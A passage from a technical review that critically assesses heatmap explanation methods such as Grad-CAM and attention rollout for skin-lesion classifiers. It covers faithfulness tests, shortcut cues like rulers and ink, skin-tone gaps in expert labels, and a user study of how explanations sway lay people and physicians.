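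Ignoring the sign of each correlation makes even a useless map score above zero on average. If rollout's correlations followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.125, then without their signs they would average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.08, matching the table. The published score is therefore compatible with no relationship between rollout and the model's output. The correlations for Chefer and colleagues' method kept their signs, so their average of 0.16 is better evidence of a relationship, although it fell to 0.07 on the COVID-19 images.

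### The foot ulcer study

*TransUNet-GradCAM* compares Grad-CAM with plain attention rollout on photographs of diabetic foot ulcers, which are closer to clinical skin images than X-rays or blood cells. Its model outlines the wound instead of choosing a diagnosis. On 200 images, 87.1% of the Grad-CAM map's total value fell inside the wound, compared with 10.2% for rollout. The map's highest value fell inside the wound in 95.9% of images for Grad-CAM and 86.6% for rollout.

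These figures measure plausibility, and Grad-CAM is likely to do well on this task. The model outputs a map of the wound, so a heatmap built from the gradient of that output should mostly overlap the wound.

The order reverses on faithfulness, where rollout scores higher (−0.069) than Grad-CAM (−0.116). Random orders average zero if both tests use the same filling, so both methods would score below random. The paper describes a value closer to zero as more faithful, but by that rule a random map would be the ideal explanation. The difference between the two methods is also small (0.15 standard deviations).

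The paper's scores on 200 images are about ten times those on a subset of 50, for which it gives the areas separately. On the subset, both methods had an insertion area of 0.0101, and the deletion areas were 0.0184 for rollout and 0.0203 for Grad-CAM. The scores, insertion minus deletion, are therefore −0.008 and −0.010. A larger sample shouldn't change an average that much, so the two calculations probably differ in some way that the paper doesn't report.

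Rollout also describes this model's six transformer layers, which may hardly affect its predictions. The layers have a CNN on either side, and direct connections carry information around them. When the team trained the model without these layers, the overlap with expert outlines went from 0.8035 to 0.8078, which is not a significant change. The team kept the transformer partly because it makes attention rollout possible. But if the model can do without these layers, even a perfect map of them is a weak explanation of its predictions.

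### Does reading the model's own routing help?

Attention maps show how the model routes information, while Grad-CAM uses gradients, and this difference might explain when each method works. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) propose in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* that the further a method is from the model's own decision mechanism, the less faithful its maps can be. They call this the native-readout hypothesis.

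One study compared attention maps and Grad-CAM on maps of semiconductor wafers, which show where a wafer has defective chips. It used attention rollout with a small ViT, and Grad-CAM with a Swin transformer and two CNNs. It trained each model three times and used 198 test images from each run. The ViT with rollout had a deletion area of 0.211, compared with 0.432 to 0.525 for the others (lower is better), even though the ViT was the least accurate classifier.

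Swin uses attention but ends with a spatial grid like a CNN's, so Jia and colleagues predicted that it would behave like the CNNs in this test. It did, which fits their claim that how a model arrives at its answer matters, not whether it is called a transformer.

The coarse grid offers a simpler explanation, however. The wafer images are only 64 by 64 pixels, and Swin's last stage reduces them to a 2 × 2 grid, so Grad-CAM can rank only four cells, while rollout on the ViT ranks 256 patches. The CNN maps also looked coarse, with a blob in much the same corner whatever the defect. Jia and colleagues count a coarse grid as part of a method's distance from the model, but a developer would want to assess grid size separately, because a finer grid is easier to obtain than a new architecture.

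The comparison also changes the model and the method at the same time, as the team acknowledges. In one example, they did apply Grad-CAM to the ViT and got a blank map, which they say is expected because the model isn't a CNN. But Grad-CAM can work on a ViT, and using tokens from before the final attention step might have given a usable map, as it did for Presacan and colleagues.

Two further results limit the hypothesis. The team also applied RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced together with the deletion test. RISE works by hiding random parts of the image, without using the model's internals, yet its deletion area was about 0.1 for every model, well below rollout's 0.211. RISE has a built-in advantage here because both it and the deletion test replace hidden regions with zeros. When the team blurred the deleted regions instead, the order of the four models reversed.

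Results on medical images give the hypothesis mixed support. In the X-ray test by Covert and colleagues, which used one model for all methods, last-layer attention beat Grad-CAM on deletion, but rollout did slightly worse than Grad-CAM. Both attention maps are computed from the model's own attention weights, so closeness to the routing can't explain why only one of them beat Grad-CAM. The hypothesis also ignores the class, so a method can follow the model's routing closely and still fail to separate the evidence for melanoma from the evidence for nevus.

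Before comparing heatmaps, it makes sense for a developer to check whether the classifier uses a class token, an average of patch tokens or a spatial grid, and whether the chosen method works with that design. A mismatch can explain a blank or meaningless heatmap, although compatibility doesn't guarantee that a heatmap is faithful.

### Faithfulness across skin tones

An average over all patients can hide a difference between groups. *Are Explanations Faithful Across Skin Tones?*, from the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces the Explanation Faithfulness Gap, which compares deletion and insertion areas between skin tones. The paper tests Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on DINOv3 and PanDerm, using a dermatology dataset with diverse skin tones.

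The faithfulness of DINOv3's maps differed significantly between skin tones, but the two measures gave opposite results for which group's maps were more faithful. PanDerm showed no significant gap in faithfulness, and its accuracy also differed less between skin tones.

A difference in confidence could produce such a reversal even if the maps were equally good. In this invented example, the model is less confident on darker skin, and every probability on the deletion and insertion curves is two-thirds of its value on lighter skin.

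| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the complete picture | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Deletion area ÷ probability for the complete picture | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Insertion area ÷ probability for the complete picture | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The maps look more faithful on darker skin when measured by deletion and on lighter skin when measured by insertion. Dividing the area under each curve by the model's probability for the full image removes both gaps. The published results fit the explanation that differences in confidence cause these gaps, since the model with smaller differences in accuracy also showed no significant gap in faithfulness. But accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so researchers would need to compare the model's confidence on the two groups directly.

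The fill used to cover removed areas can also create a gap between skin tones. A black square changes a picture of pale skin far more than one of dark skin, so the same removal may affect the model's output more for pale skin. Attention masking avoids this problem because it doesn't need a fill.

PanDerm's result doesn't prove that its maps are equally faithful for everyone. Suppose the difference between two groups is 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.11. That difference isn't statistically significant, but the true gap could still be as large as 0.11. To claim equal faithfulness, researchers should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. They should also compare each group's maps with random removal orders for that group, because maps that are equally uninformative on all skin tones would show no gap.

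## Finding out whether the model uses rulers, ink or dark corners

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on ink can study its heatmaps or change the ink and run the model again. The second approach has produced the clearest evidence on skin images. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a CNN on 130 lesions, 23 malignant and 107 benign, each pictured once with surgical markings and once without. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) recount in *Skin Deep Unlearning* that the markings sharply lowered the specificity (the share of benign lesions that the model correctly clears) and also lowered the AUC. Both sets showed the same lesions, so the extra false alarms must have come from the ink or from some other difference between the pictures, such as the lighting.

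In 2021 the same group found a similar effect for rulers. Rulers digitally pasted into the pictures did not have a significantly different effect from real ones. This is useful to developers because pasting in a ruler is much easier than photographing a patient again.

Winkler's model and training data are proprietary, so Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei recreated the bias in their own model. They took a set of ISIC images, removed the benign lesions marked with ink and duplicated the melanomas marked with ink, so that ink predicted melanoma, as in the purple pen example.

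### Accuracy with the lesion covered

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, tested how well a CNN can recognise melanoma when the lesion is hidden. They altered 2,594 ISIC images in three ways: blackening the lesion but leaving its outline, covering it with a black box, and enlarging the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of a 299-by-299 image. They trained a new network on each version and tested it on images altered in the same way. They also tested ISIC-trained networks on 872 images from a teaching atlas.

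The follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), repeated the experiment but replaced the skin around each lesion with the average training image. The table gives the AUC, which is 50% for random guessing.

| Version | ISIC | ISIC, averaged background | Trained on ISIC, tested on the atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion visible | 86.3% | 81.5% | 83.5% |
| Lesion blackened | 77.3% | 72.7% | 72.3% |
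| Lesion behind a box | 77.1% | 67.0% | 71.3% |
| Box over about 70% of the image | 71.1% | 59.8% | 71.5% |

Even with the largest box, the network scored 71.1%, while 157 German dermatologists had averaged 67% on a benchmark of 100 dermoscopic images. This comparison is weaker evidence against the network than it seems, because the network and the dermatologists were tested on different images and the network had trained on pictures from the same archive.

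With an averaged background, the pictures differ only in the box, so the AUC of 59.8% almost certainly comes from the box's position and size. Boxes for very large lesions were larger than the minimum, and boxes for lesions near the edge were off-centre. Using the real background raised the AUC by another 11 points, which is better evidence of cues in the surrounding skin.

These networks were trained on images with no visible lesion, so they could only use what was left. Their results show that the datasets contain shortcuts, but a network trained on images with visible lesions may use those shortcuts much less.

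Bissoto and colleagues came closer to an answer with "trap sets". They labelled seven artefacts by hand: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. They chose training and test images so that the artefacts correlated strongly with malignancy in both sets, but in opposite directions. A small CNN, ResNet18, scored an AUC of 44.7% on the trap test, which is worse than guessing, compared with 72.2% on the atlas. The model relied heavily on the artefacts even though the lesion was visible in every image. The team had deliberately strengthened the correlations, so a model trained on ordinary data may rely on artefacts less.

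Each artefact correlated only modestly with malignancy in the original data. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that networks combine several weak cues or, as they think more likely, use differences between cameras and procedures that people cannot see. A developer's list of suspected cues is therefore probably incomplete.

The team had hoped heatmaps would show which features their networks used. But guided backpropagation failed on their complex architecture, and the Grad-CAM maps were too coarse because Inceptionv4, their main network, ends with a grid of only 8 × 8 cells.

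Instead, they searched for images that the network represented similarly. The network trained on complete images grouped oval outlines together, whether they came from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion. A heatmap that peaked in a dark corner could have shown where the network responded, but not that it was responding to an oval shape.

### Averaging heatmaps over the ink

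A single heatmap that highlights ink could be a fluke. In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) therefore averaged the maps over a dataset of 12,563 clinical photographs with diagnoses confirmed by histopathology. About two-thirds of the photographs contained ink marking the biopsy site. They trained the same CNN architecture, DenseNet-121, on versions of the data with different links between ink and diagnosis.

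| Training set | Melanomas with ink | Nevi with ink | Basal cell carcinomas with ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58% | 48% | 74% |
| Balanced | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Ink-only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A separate network outlined the ink in each picture. With A for the set of ink pixels and g for a pixel's heatmap value, the average saliency on ink is:

m = (1/|A|) Σ g(i, j), summed over the pixels in A

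The team used Grad-CAM and a version of gradient × input whose pixel values add up roughly to the model's confidence. Because m is the average value of the pixels in a mark, it doesn't account for the mark's size. For example, 1,000 ink pixels averaging 0.0002 contribute 0.2 in total, twice as much as 100 pixels averaging 0.001, but their m is only a fifth as large.

Saliency on ink varied more between diagnoses for the baseline model than for the other two, as expected if the baseline model had learned to associate ink with certain diagnoses. With balanced data, the variance fell from 0.007 to 0.003, but this change was not statistically significant (P = 0.33).

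The baseline model appeared to treat ink as evidence for melanoma and for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth that is often dark. This is surprising because ink was less common in melanomas than in the dataset as a whole, so a model that learned only from these frequencies should treat ink as weak evidence against melanoma. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink looks like skin pigment, but they had not yet tested this. If they are right, balancing the data may not completely solve the problem.

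Their strongest evidence comes from an experiment without heatmaps. When they replaced everything except the ink with the average colour, the baseline model kept its original prediction in 52% of the images. The balanced model switched to "other", which can serve as a refusal to diagnose, in 79%. A network trained on the ink alone reached only 28% accuracy, no better than always choosing the most common diagnosis, so the ink contained little diagnostic information.

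Some of that 52% may be coincidence. If the model gives the same diagnosis for most blanked pictures, it will match its original prediction for some of them whatever the ink looks like. Breaking down the predictions by diagnosis would help separate this effect from reliance on ink.

Ordinary performance figures gave little warning of the problem. The average AUC was 0.757 for the baseline model and 0.746 for the balanced one.

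### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Pfau and colleagues knew to examine the ink. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help when the user does not know what to look for. They planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each cue accompanied a single class during training.

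To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images that the model had not assigned to that class:

spurious score = share of these images that the model assigns to the class once the cue is present

They called a model contaminated if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. They then compared maps from both kinds of model, made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation.

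When the team knew the cue and examined images that contained it, the maps could reveal reliance on the visible cues (the tag and the stripes), but they were less effective for the blurred background. On images without the cue, the maps did not reliably distinguish contaminated models from normal ones. Some maps also highlighted a cue that the model did not rely on, so a highlighted ruler on a skin image could be a false alarm.

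A map can't highlight a ruler that isn't in the picture, so a developer who examines only pictures without rulers will never see the shortcut. The model might even treat the absence of a ruler as evidence that a lesion is harmless, which a map can't show because no pixels correspond to the missing ruler.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw different kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. None of the explanations helped people detect a shortcut they had not been warned about. Among those who had been warned, only one kind of explanation helped. It measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, and it worked only for visible cues.

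This study did not test Grad-CAM, attention maps or skin images, so its results may not carry over in detail. It also left out models with spurious scores between 0.1 and 0.85, where many real classifiers that rely partly on rulers would probably fall. But the problem of absent cues applies to every heatmap.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown shortcuts. Heatmaps have raised useful suspicions in practice. Young and colleagues noticed dark corners on the map of one of their melanoma models, and a well-known LIME example showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In both cases, the cue was large, visible and present in the pictures that people examined. Checking maps for such cues is worthwhile, but unremarkable maps do not rule out a shortcut.

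### Colour, texture, size and lighting

Some cues are spread across the whole image. Suppose a bluish tint raises the melanoma score by 0.005 for each of the 196 patches, or 0.98 in total. The lesion covers ten patches, and each raises the score by a further 0.05, or 0.5 in total. Even a perfectly faithful map would give the lesion patches a value of 0.055 and the others 0.005. Min-max scaling turns these values into 1 and 0, so the map shows a red lesion on a blue background and hides the tint, although the tint contributed almost twice as much as the lesion.

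A heatmap that highlights the lesion is ambiguous too, because the same patches could light up whether the model is using the lesion's colour, texture, border or size. Size can be a shortcut even though dermatologists use it, because the pictures vary in scale. A small mole photographed up close can fill as much of the frame as a large one.

Counterfactual images can help with such cues. A counterfactual is an altered version of a picture that looks realistic but gets a different prediction. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used them to examine five dermatology classifiers, including two smartphone apps. The procedure had four steps:

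1. Train a second network to alter skin images so that the classifier's output changes, with as few other changes as possible.
2. For each picture, generate one version that the classifier considers benign and one that it considers malignant.
3. Discard pairs with visible flaws or with predictions on the wrong side of the threshold.
4. Ask two dermatologists, working independently and without knowing which classifier was involved, to record how the two versions differ.

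Across thousands of images, the most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which dermatologists also consider. But the classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin. More prominent skin grooves made two of them more likely to predict benign, and hair usually had the same effect in dermoscopic images. In clinical photographs, darker background skin consistently shifted predictions towards malignant, which is worrying for patients with dark skin.

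The dermatologists also noticed that some backgrounds were pinker, often across the whole picture, as if the lighting or the camera's colour balance had changed. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by shifting the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images. Pinker images got more benign predictions from the classifier DeepDerm and more malignant ones from the app Scanoma, which agreed with the counterfactuals. A change in lighting could therefore change the result for the same lesion.

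DeGrave and colleagues suspect that heatmaps would have missed most of the attributes they found. That seems right for lighting and skin texture. A heatmap might well highlight a lesion whose darkness mattered, but the viewer would have to guess why it was highlighted.

A generated counterfactual pair usually differs in several ways at once, so it does not show how much each difference contributed. How often the dermatologists noted a difference does not measure its effect either, because they could overlook a subtle change that strongly affected the output. The team could confirm the effect of colour because software can change colour alone, but existing tools could not reliably edit most of the other attributes one at a time. Counterfactuals are therefore best for finding attributes that might affect the output, which the developer should then test individually where software allows.

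### Testing one cue at a time

These studies suggest a procedure for checking a skin classifier:

1. List the suspected cues before looking at any heatmap. The seven artefacts above are a good start, along with lighting, skin tone and skin texture. Count how often each cue occurs with each diagnosis in the training data, but keep those with weak correlations, since a model may combine them.
2. Make pairs of pictures that differ only in the cue. Photograph the same lesion with and without a ruler where possible. Otherwise, paste rulers into pictures that have none, and cover existing rulers with skin from elsewhere in the same picture. For lighting, shift the colours of the whole picture.
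3. Make a harmless edit of the same size in the same place, such as pasting in a strip of skin, to measure the effect of editing itself.
4. Run the complete system on all the pictures. Record the change in each class score and the share of diagnoses that change.
5. Make heatmaps for the pictures that contain the cue, and check whether they predicted the result.

Tests should both add and remove each cue. Adding a ruler to a nevus shows whether the ruler can cause a false alarm. Removing one from a melanoma may change the probability very little if the lesion alone already produces a high melanoma score. In a model with two diagnoses, for example, the melanoma score might exceed the nevus score by 6 with the ruler and by 4 without it. The probability of melanoma would fall only from 99.8% to 98.2%, so the effect is much easier to see in the scores.

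Suppose a developer pastes a ruler into 160 pictures that the model classified as nevi, and the model now classifies 24 of them as melanomas. Pasting in the harmless strip of skin instead changes only four. The spurious score for the ruler is 24/160 = 0.15, far below the 0.85 that Adebayo and colleagues required of a contaminated model. But the ruler would cause about one extra false alarm for every eight such lesions, a serious problem for a clinic.

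The next table gives invented results for three cues, including the average share of each heatmap's total value that falls on the cue.

| Cue | Share of the picture | Share of the heatmap | Change in melanoma score | Change from harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 6% | 30% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Ink | 5% | 4% | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Pink tint | 100% | 100% | −0.6 | 0 |

Using the heatmaps, the developer would suspect the ruler, which has no more effect than a strip of skin, and miss the ink, which has the largest effect. The tint covers the whole picture, so its share of the map is always 100% and contains no information.

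Most of the tests described here used CNNs, but the procedure also works for vision transformers because it needs only the model's outputs. A developer with access to the model's internals can also use attention masking to remove a ruler.

If a foundation model such as PanDerm stays fixed and only a linear classifier is trained on top, the developer can locate the problem more precisely. Let z be the vector that the classifier receives and w its weights for melanoma. Adding a ruler then changes the melanoma score by:

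w · (z with ruler − z without ruler)

If z changes a lot but this product is close to zero, the foundation model encodes the ruler but the classifier does not use it. If the product is large, training a new linear classifier on balanced data may be enough to fix the shortcut, which takes far less compute than retraining the whole model.

### A ruler edited out of the map

In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) use heatmaps to make a melanoma classifier less dependent on the background. They trained a CNN on HAM10000 and found that Grad-CAM++ consistently highlighted a ruler in the upper right corner. Their software sets this corner (the top 30% and right-hand 40% of the picture) to zero in the Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients maps. It then combines the maps into an outline of the lesion, replaces the skin outside it with synthetic skin of various tones, and retrains the model on the new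 pictures.

Attia and Mukherjee mention two possible reasons why Grad-CAM++ highlights the ruler. The method may respond to the ruler's sharp edges even though the ruler hardly affects the prediction, or the model may use the ruler as a sign of melanoma. Setting the corner to zero makes the outline of the lesion more accurate, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct, and it doesn't change the original model's predictions.

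To help find out whether the model uses a highlighted ruler, the developer could cover the ruler with skin in the image and rerun the original model. If the melanoma score falls, the model was using the ruler. If the score doesn't change, and pasting rulers into other pictures has no effect either, the highlight more likely comes from the explanation method. The developer could then randomise the model's weights and see whether the ruler stays highlighted.

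The paper does test the background as a whole, by replacing it with synthetic skin in six tones. This changed the original model's diagnosis in 19.8% of cases, compared with 5.4% after retraining. But the replacement can remove rulers, hair and dark corners along with the original skin tone. The lesion outlines had an average overlap of only 0.42 with expert outlines (1 would be perfect), so some replacements may also have removed part of the lesion. The variation between the six tones is better evidence about skin tone, because all six backgrounds are synthetic. The melanoma probability varied by 0.250 on average for the original model and by 0.123 for the retrained one.

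The retraining used synthetic backgrounds like those in the test, which gave the retrained model an advantage. On 100 real images of darker skin, its accuracy was 66%, compared with 64% for the original, so the benefit for real patients remains unproven.

Choosing the model with more of its heatmap inside the lesion would have meant choosing the less robust one. On unaltered pictures, 55% of the original model's Grad-CAM++ map fell inside the lesion, compared with 44% for the retrained model, but the original model's diagnosis changed more often with the background.

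### Heatmaps as warnings of errors

If shortcuts cause errors, an unusual heatmap might warn a clinician that a particular prediction is wrong. Pfau and colleagues tested this by ranking images by their saliency on ink and measuring accuracy as they included images with higher values. Accuracy fell for diagnoses other than melanoma and seborrheic keratosis (rank correlation −0.889) but rose for those two (0.806). This is consistent with the model treating ink as evidence for both.

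These correlations look stronger than they are, because each group of images contains all the previous ones, which makes neighbouring accuracy figures similar. A clinician also could not use the two groups, since sorting a new patient into one of them requires knowing the diagnosis. When the team analysed all diagnoses together, one way of aggregating the Grad-CAM maps and one way of aggregating gradient × input both failed to predict the model's errors.

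Fernandez, Guzmán-Ponce and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry in Explainable AI*, looked at the shape of the map instead of its position. They trained three CNNs and two transformers, Swin-Tiny and MaxViT-Tiny, on 2,357 ISIC images with nine diagnoses. They then made maps with Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, a related method that combines several layers, and measured five properties. One was entropy, where p_i is pixel i's share of the map's total value:

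H = −Σ p_i log p_i

A map's entropy is zero if one pixel has all the value and highest if every pixel has the same value. The Gini coefficient, by contrast, is high for concentrated maps. For the transformers, both measures differed between correct and incorrect predictions (p < 0.001), and correct predictions tended to have more concentrated maps. The differences were weaker and less consistent for the CNNs.

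Fernandez and colleagues propose that software could use these measures to flag unreliable predictions, but a measure can differ significantly between right and wrong predictions and still be poor at telling them apart. Their test set had about 471 images, and Swin-Tiny, the most accurate model, misclassified about 103. With samples of this size, a p-value of 0.001 can correspond to an AUC of only 0.61 for distinguishing wrong predictions from right ones. The paper doesn't report the actual AUC, which may be higher.

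An alarm would also have to provide information beyond the model's own probability, which is already available and often lower for errors. Lesion size could also explain part of the difference, since a large lesion may produce a diffuse map and may be harder to classify. The paper's own example doesn't follow the general pattern, because two CNNs that misclassified a nevus had maps focused on the centre, while the three models that classified it correctly had maps with several separate regions.

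An alarm based on map quality could do harm when a model relies on a shortcut. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that predictions with high-quality maps could go to faster review. A model that diagnoses melanoma from a small ink mark could produce a very concentrated map, so its prediction could be among those reviewed faster.

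## What clinicians make of heatmaps

A developer can edit a suspected cue out of a picture and rerun the model, but a clinician normally sees only the prediction and the finished heatmap, and has to decide from these whether to believe the model. Researchers have compared heatmaps with outlines drawn by experts and measured how seeing a heatmap changes people's decisions.

### Scoring a map against an expert's outline

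The usual score is intersection over union (IoU). The software first turns the heatmap into a region by keeping only the values above a threshold. With M for that region and E for the expert's outline, IoU and its close relative, the Dice score, are:

IoU = |M ∩ E| / |M ∪ E|,  Dice = 2|M ∩ E| / (|M| + |E|)

Both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical regions). Suppose a lesion covers 40 of a picture's 196 patches, and a developer applies three thresholds to the same heatmap.

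| Threshold | Patches kept | Of these, inside the lesion | IoU | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Medium | 50 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| High | 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The score depends heavily on the threshold, so authors should choose it in advance and report it. The high threshold gives the worst score even though every patch it keeps lies inside the lesion. A region inside the lesion cannot have a higher IoU than the share of the lesion it covers, so a map that marks only one small structure gets a low IoU even if the diagnosis depended on that structure.

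Neither formula uses the model's output, so these scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

Some papers give such a score a name that suggests it measures more than it does. *EnsembleSkinNet* (Cherukuri and Vara Prasad, 2025) combines four CNNs trained on HAM10000 and reports an "explainability accuracy" of 96.5%, meaning the share of Grad-CAM maps that highlight the correct region. Elsewhere, the paper defines the measure as the share of images in which the map and a dermatologist's lesion mask have an IoU of at least 0.7, and gives it as 93.6%. It describes the second figure as an average by class, which might explain the difference if the first is an average over images.

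Both figures are surprisingly high. To reach an IoU of 0.7, a map has to cover at least 70% of the lesion and very little else, but two of the four CNNs normally end with a grid of only 7 × 7 cells at this image size. The paper's heatmap formula also can't be the whole calculation, because it contains only the average gradient of each channel, which is a single number with no position in the image. The purple ink example shows why close overlap with the lesion is not a reason to consider the model trustworthy, although Cherukuri and Vara Prasad argue that it is.

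A lesion mask shows where the lesion is, but not which of its features a dermatologist would use to diagnose it. DermXDB, an earlier benchmark for CNNs, is a more demanding test of plausibility because it compares Grad-CAM maps with dermatologists' explanations of their diagnoses.

In *DVM-SLC*, Çetinel, Gül and Öztaş Kara (2026) are more careful about what an expert review can establish. Their model chooses among 11 diagnoses using a clinical photograph and a dermoscopic image of the same lesion, along with the patient's age, sex, lesion site and skin tone. It is correct in 70% of cases. In a structured review, a dermatologist assessed whether the regions highlighted by the Grad-CAM maps from both image branches located the lesion and matched clinically meaningful features. The paper describes this review as qualitative, not as a quantitative validation of the locations the maps highlight.

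A dermatologist's review of heatmaps is useful, though limited. The dermatologist can notice that a map covers a pigment network or plain skin, and either observation gives the developer something to test.

### Expert labels that vary with skin tone

Comparing maps with expert labels also assumes that the labels are equally good for all patients. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) checked this for SkinCon, a dataset of Fitzpatrick17k photographs labelled for 48 visible signs, such as redness, scale and papules (small bumps). After they removed near-duplicates, only 242 of the remaining 2,217 labelled photographs showed dark skin.

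Some diseases cause more redness than others, and the mix of diseases differs between skin tones. To allow for this, the team fitted a separate starting level for each disease:

log odds(sign labelled) = α_disease + β × (1 for dark skin, 0 for light skin)

The odds ratio, e^β, compares the odds of a label on dark skin with the odds on light skin within the same disease. For redness it was 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.23). If experts label redness in 60% of the light-skin pictures of a disease, this ratio corresponds to about 20% of the dark-skin pictures. Experts were more likely to label darkened and lightened patches on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.19 and 4.50. Scale and papules, which don't depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

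Redness has less contrast on dark skin and often looks violet, so annotators working from photographs probably missed some of it. Li and colleagues tried to confirm this with captions that dermatologists had checked, but only 109 images were suitable, and the result was too imprecise to settle the question. The dermatologists had also seen the same photographs, so they may have missed the same signs. The difference in pigment changes may be partly real, because inflammation leaves dark patches more often on darker skin.

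A model trained on the labels learned the same pattern. Its odds ratio for redness on unseen images was 0.25, although it never received the patient's skin type. The team also tried three automatic methods for finding wrong labels, but all three were worse at finding possible omissions of redness than a baseline that used only the disease.

SkinCon's labels apply to whole pictures and don't outline the signs, so this audit doesn't directly measure errors in outlines. But experts who outline redness from the same photographs would probably miss it in the same places. A heatmap that correctly marked faint redness on dark skin would then score lower because it didn't match their outlines. Anyone who scores maps against expert outlines should therefore report results separately by skin tone and ask annotators to look for violet or dusky areas as well as red ones.

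### An experiment with 623 lay people and 153 physicians

A heatmap's agreement with experts doesn't show how it affects decisions. The largest experiment covered here is reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a 2025 preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version on 4 August 2026. Its title is *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The figures below come from the preprint.

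The 623 lay people each classified 12 photographs as melanoma or nevus. The 153 primary care physicians each saw 12 photographs, mostly of four conditions, including Lyme disease and atopic dermatitis, and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Neither group received the patient's history.

Everyone in the experiment saw an AI prediction with a confidence level. The team randomly assigned each participant to see one of four displays:

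- the prediction and confidence alone
- the same with a Grad-CAM heatmap
- the same with three similar images that had the predicted diagnosis
- the same with a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images

GPT-4V only wrote reasons for the prediction it was given, even when that prediction was wrong. The experiments took place between March and September 2024, so the results for written explanations may not hold for newer language models.

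The team chose the photographs so that the AI was wrong on exactly two of each lay person's 12 images and about 2.5 of each physician's. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from people's answers without the AI to their answers with it.

| Shown with the prediction | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, first diagnosis correct | Physicians, any of three correct |
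|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

### What the heatmap did for lay people

With all displays combined, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Almost all of the gain came from nevi, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The AI therefore mainly prevented false alarms and did little to help people recognise melanoma.

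Heatmaps did not seem to help people catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 15.3 points with a heatmap and 14.6 without one. Accuracy also rose slightly more with a heatmap when the AI was right, so if the heatmaps had any effect, they made people follow the AI a little more in both cases.

Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding the heatmap widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice by an estimated 1.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.3 points narrower to 12.5 points wider. The experiment found no clear effect of heatmaps, but a substantial effect in either direction remains possible.

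Written explanations had a clearer effect, widening the same gap by 11.3 points (interval 1.0 to 21.6). Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent text gives people a complete explanation, whereas a heatmap leaves them to work out what the coloured area means. Three dermatologists had rated the quality of the heatmaps, the similar images and the texts. When the AI was right, lay people gained about 11 points more from poorly rated texts than from poorly rated heatmaps, so they seem to have found it hard to recognise a weak text.

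The benefit of any display depends on how often the AI is right. With a heatmap, people gained 9.5 points when the AI was right and lost 15.3 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, the gains and losses would cancel out at an AI accuracy of 15.3 / (9.5 + 15.3), or about 62%. Below that, people would do better without it. In practice, users might notice a poor model's frequent errors and follow it less.

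It is also unclear what the heatmaps in this part of the experiment represented. The model was a ViT with 32-pixel patches, which gives only 49 cells at the usual image size. Xu and colleagues write that they applied Grad-CAM to the last layer, but that layer's output often gives a blank map on a ViT, so they may have used another point in the network. The dermatologists' ratings measured plausibility, and the dermatologists agreed only moderately (0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for informativeness, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a typical-looking Grad-CAM map, and they might respond differently to one that had passed a faithfulness test.

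### Did physicians do best without an explanation?

According to Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". A HospiMedica news report, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), repeats the claim.

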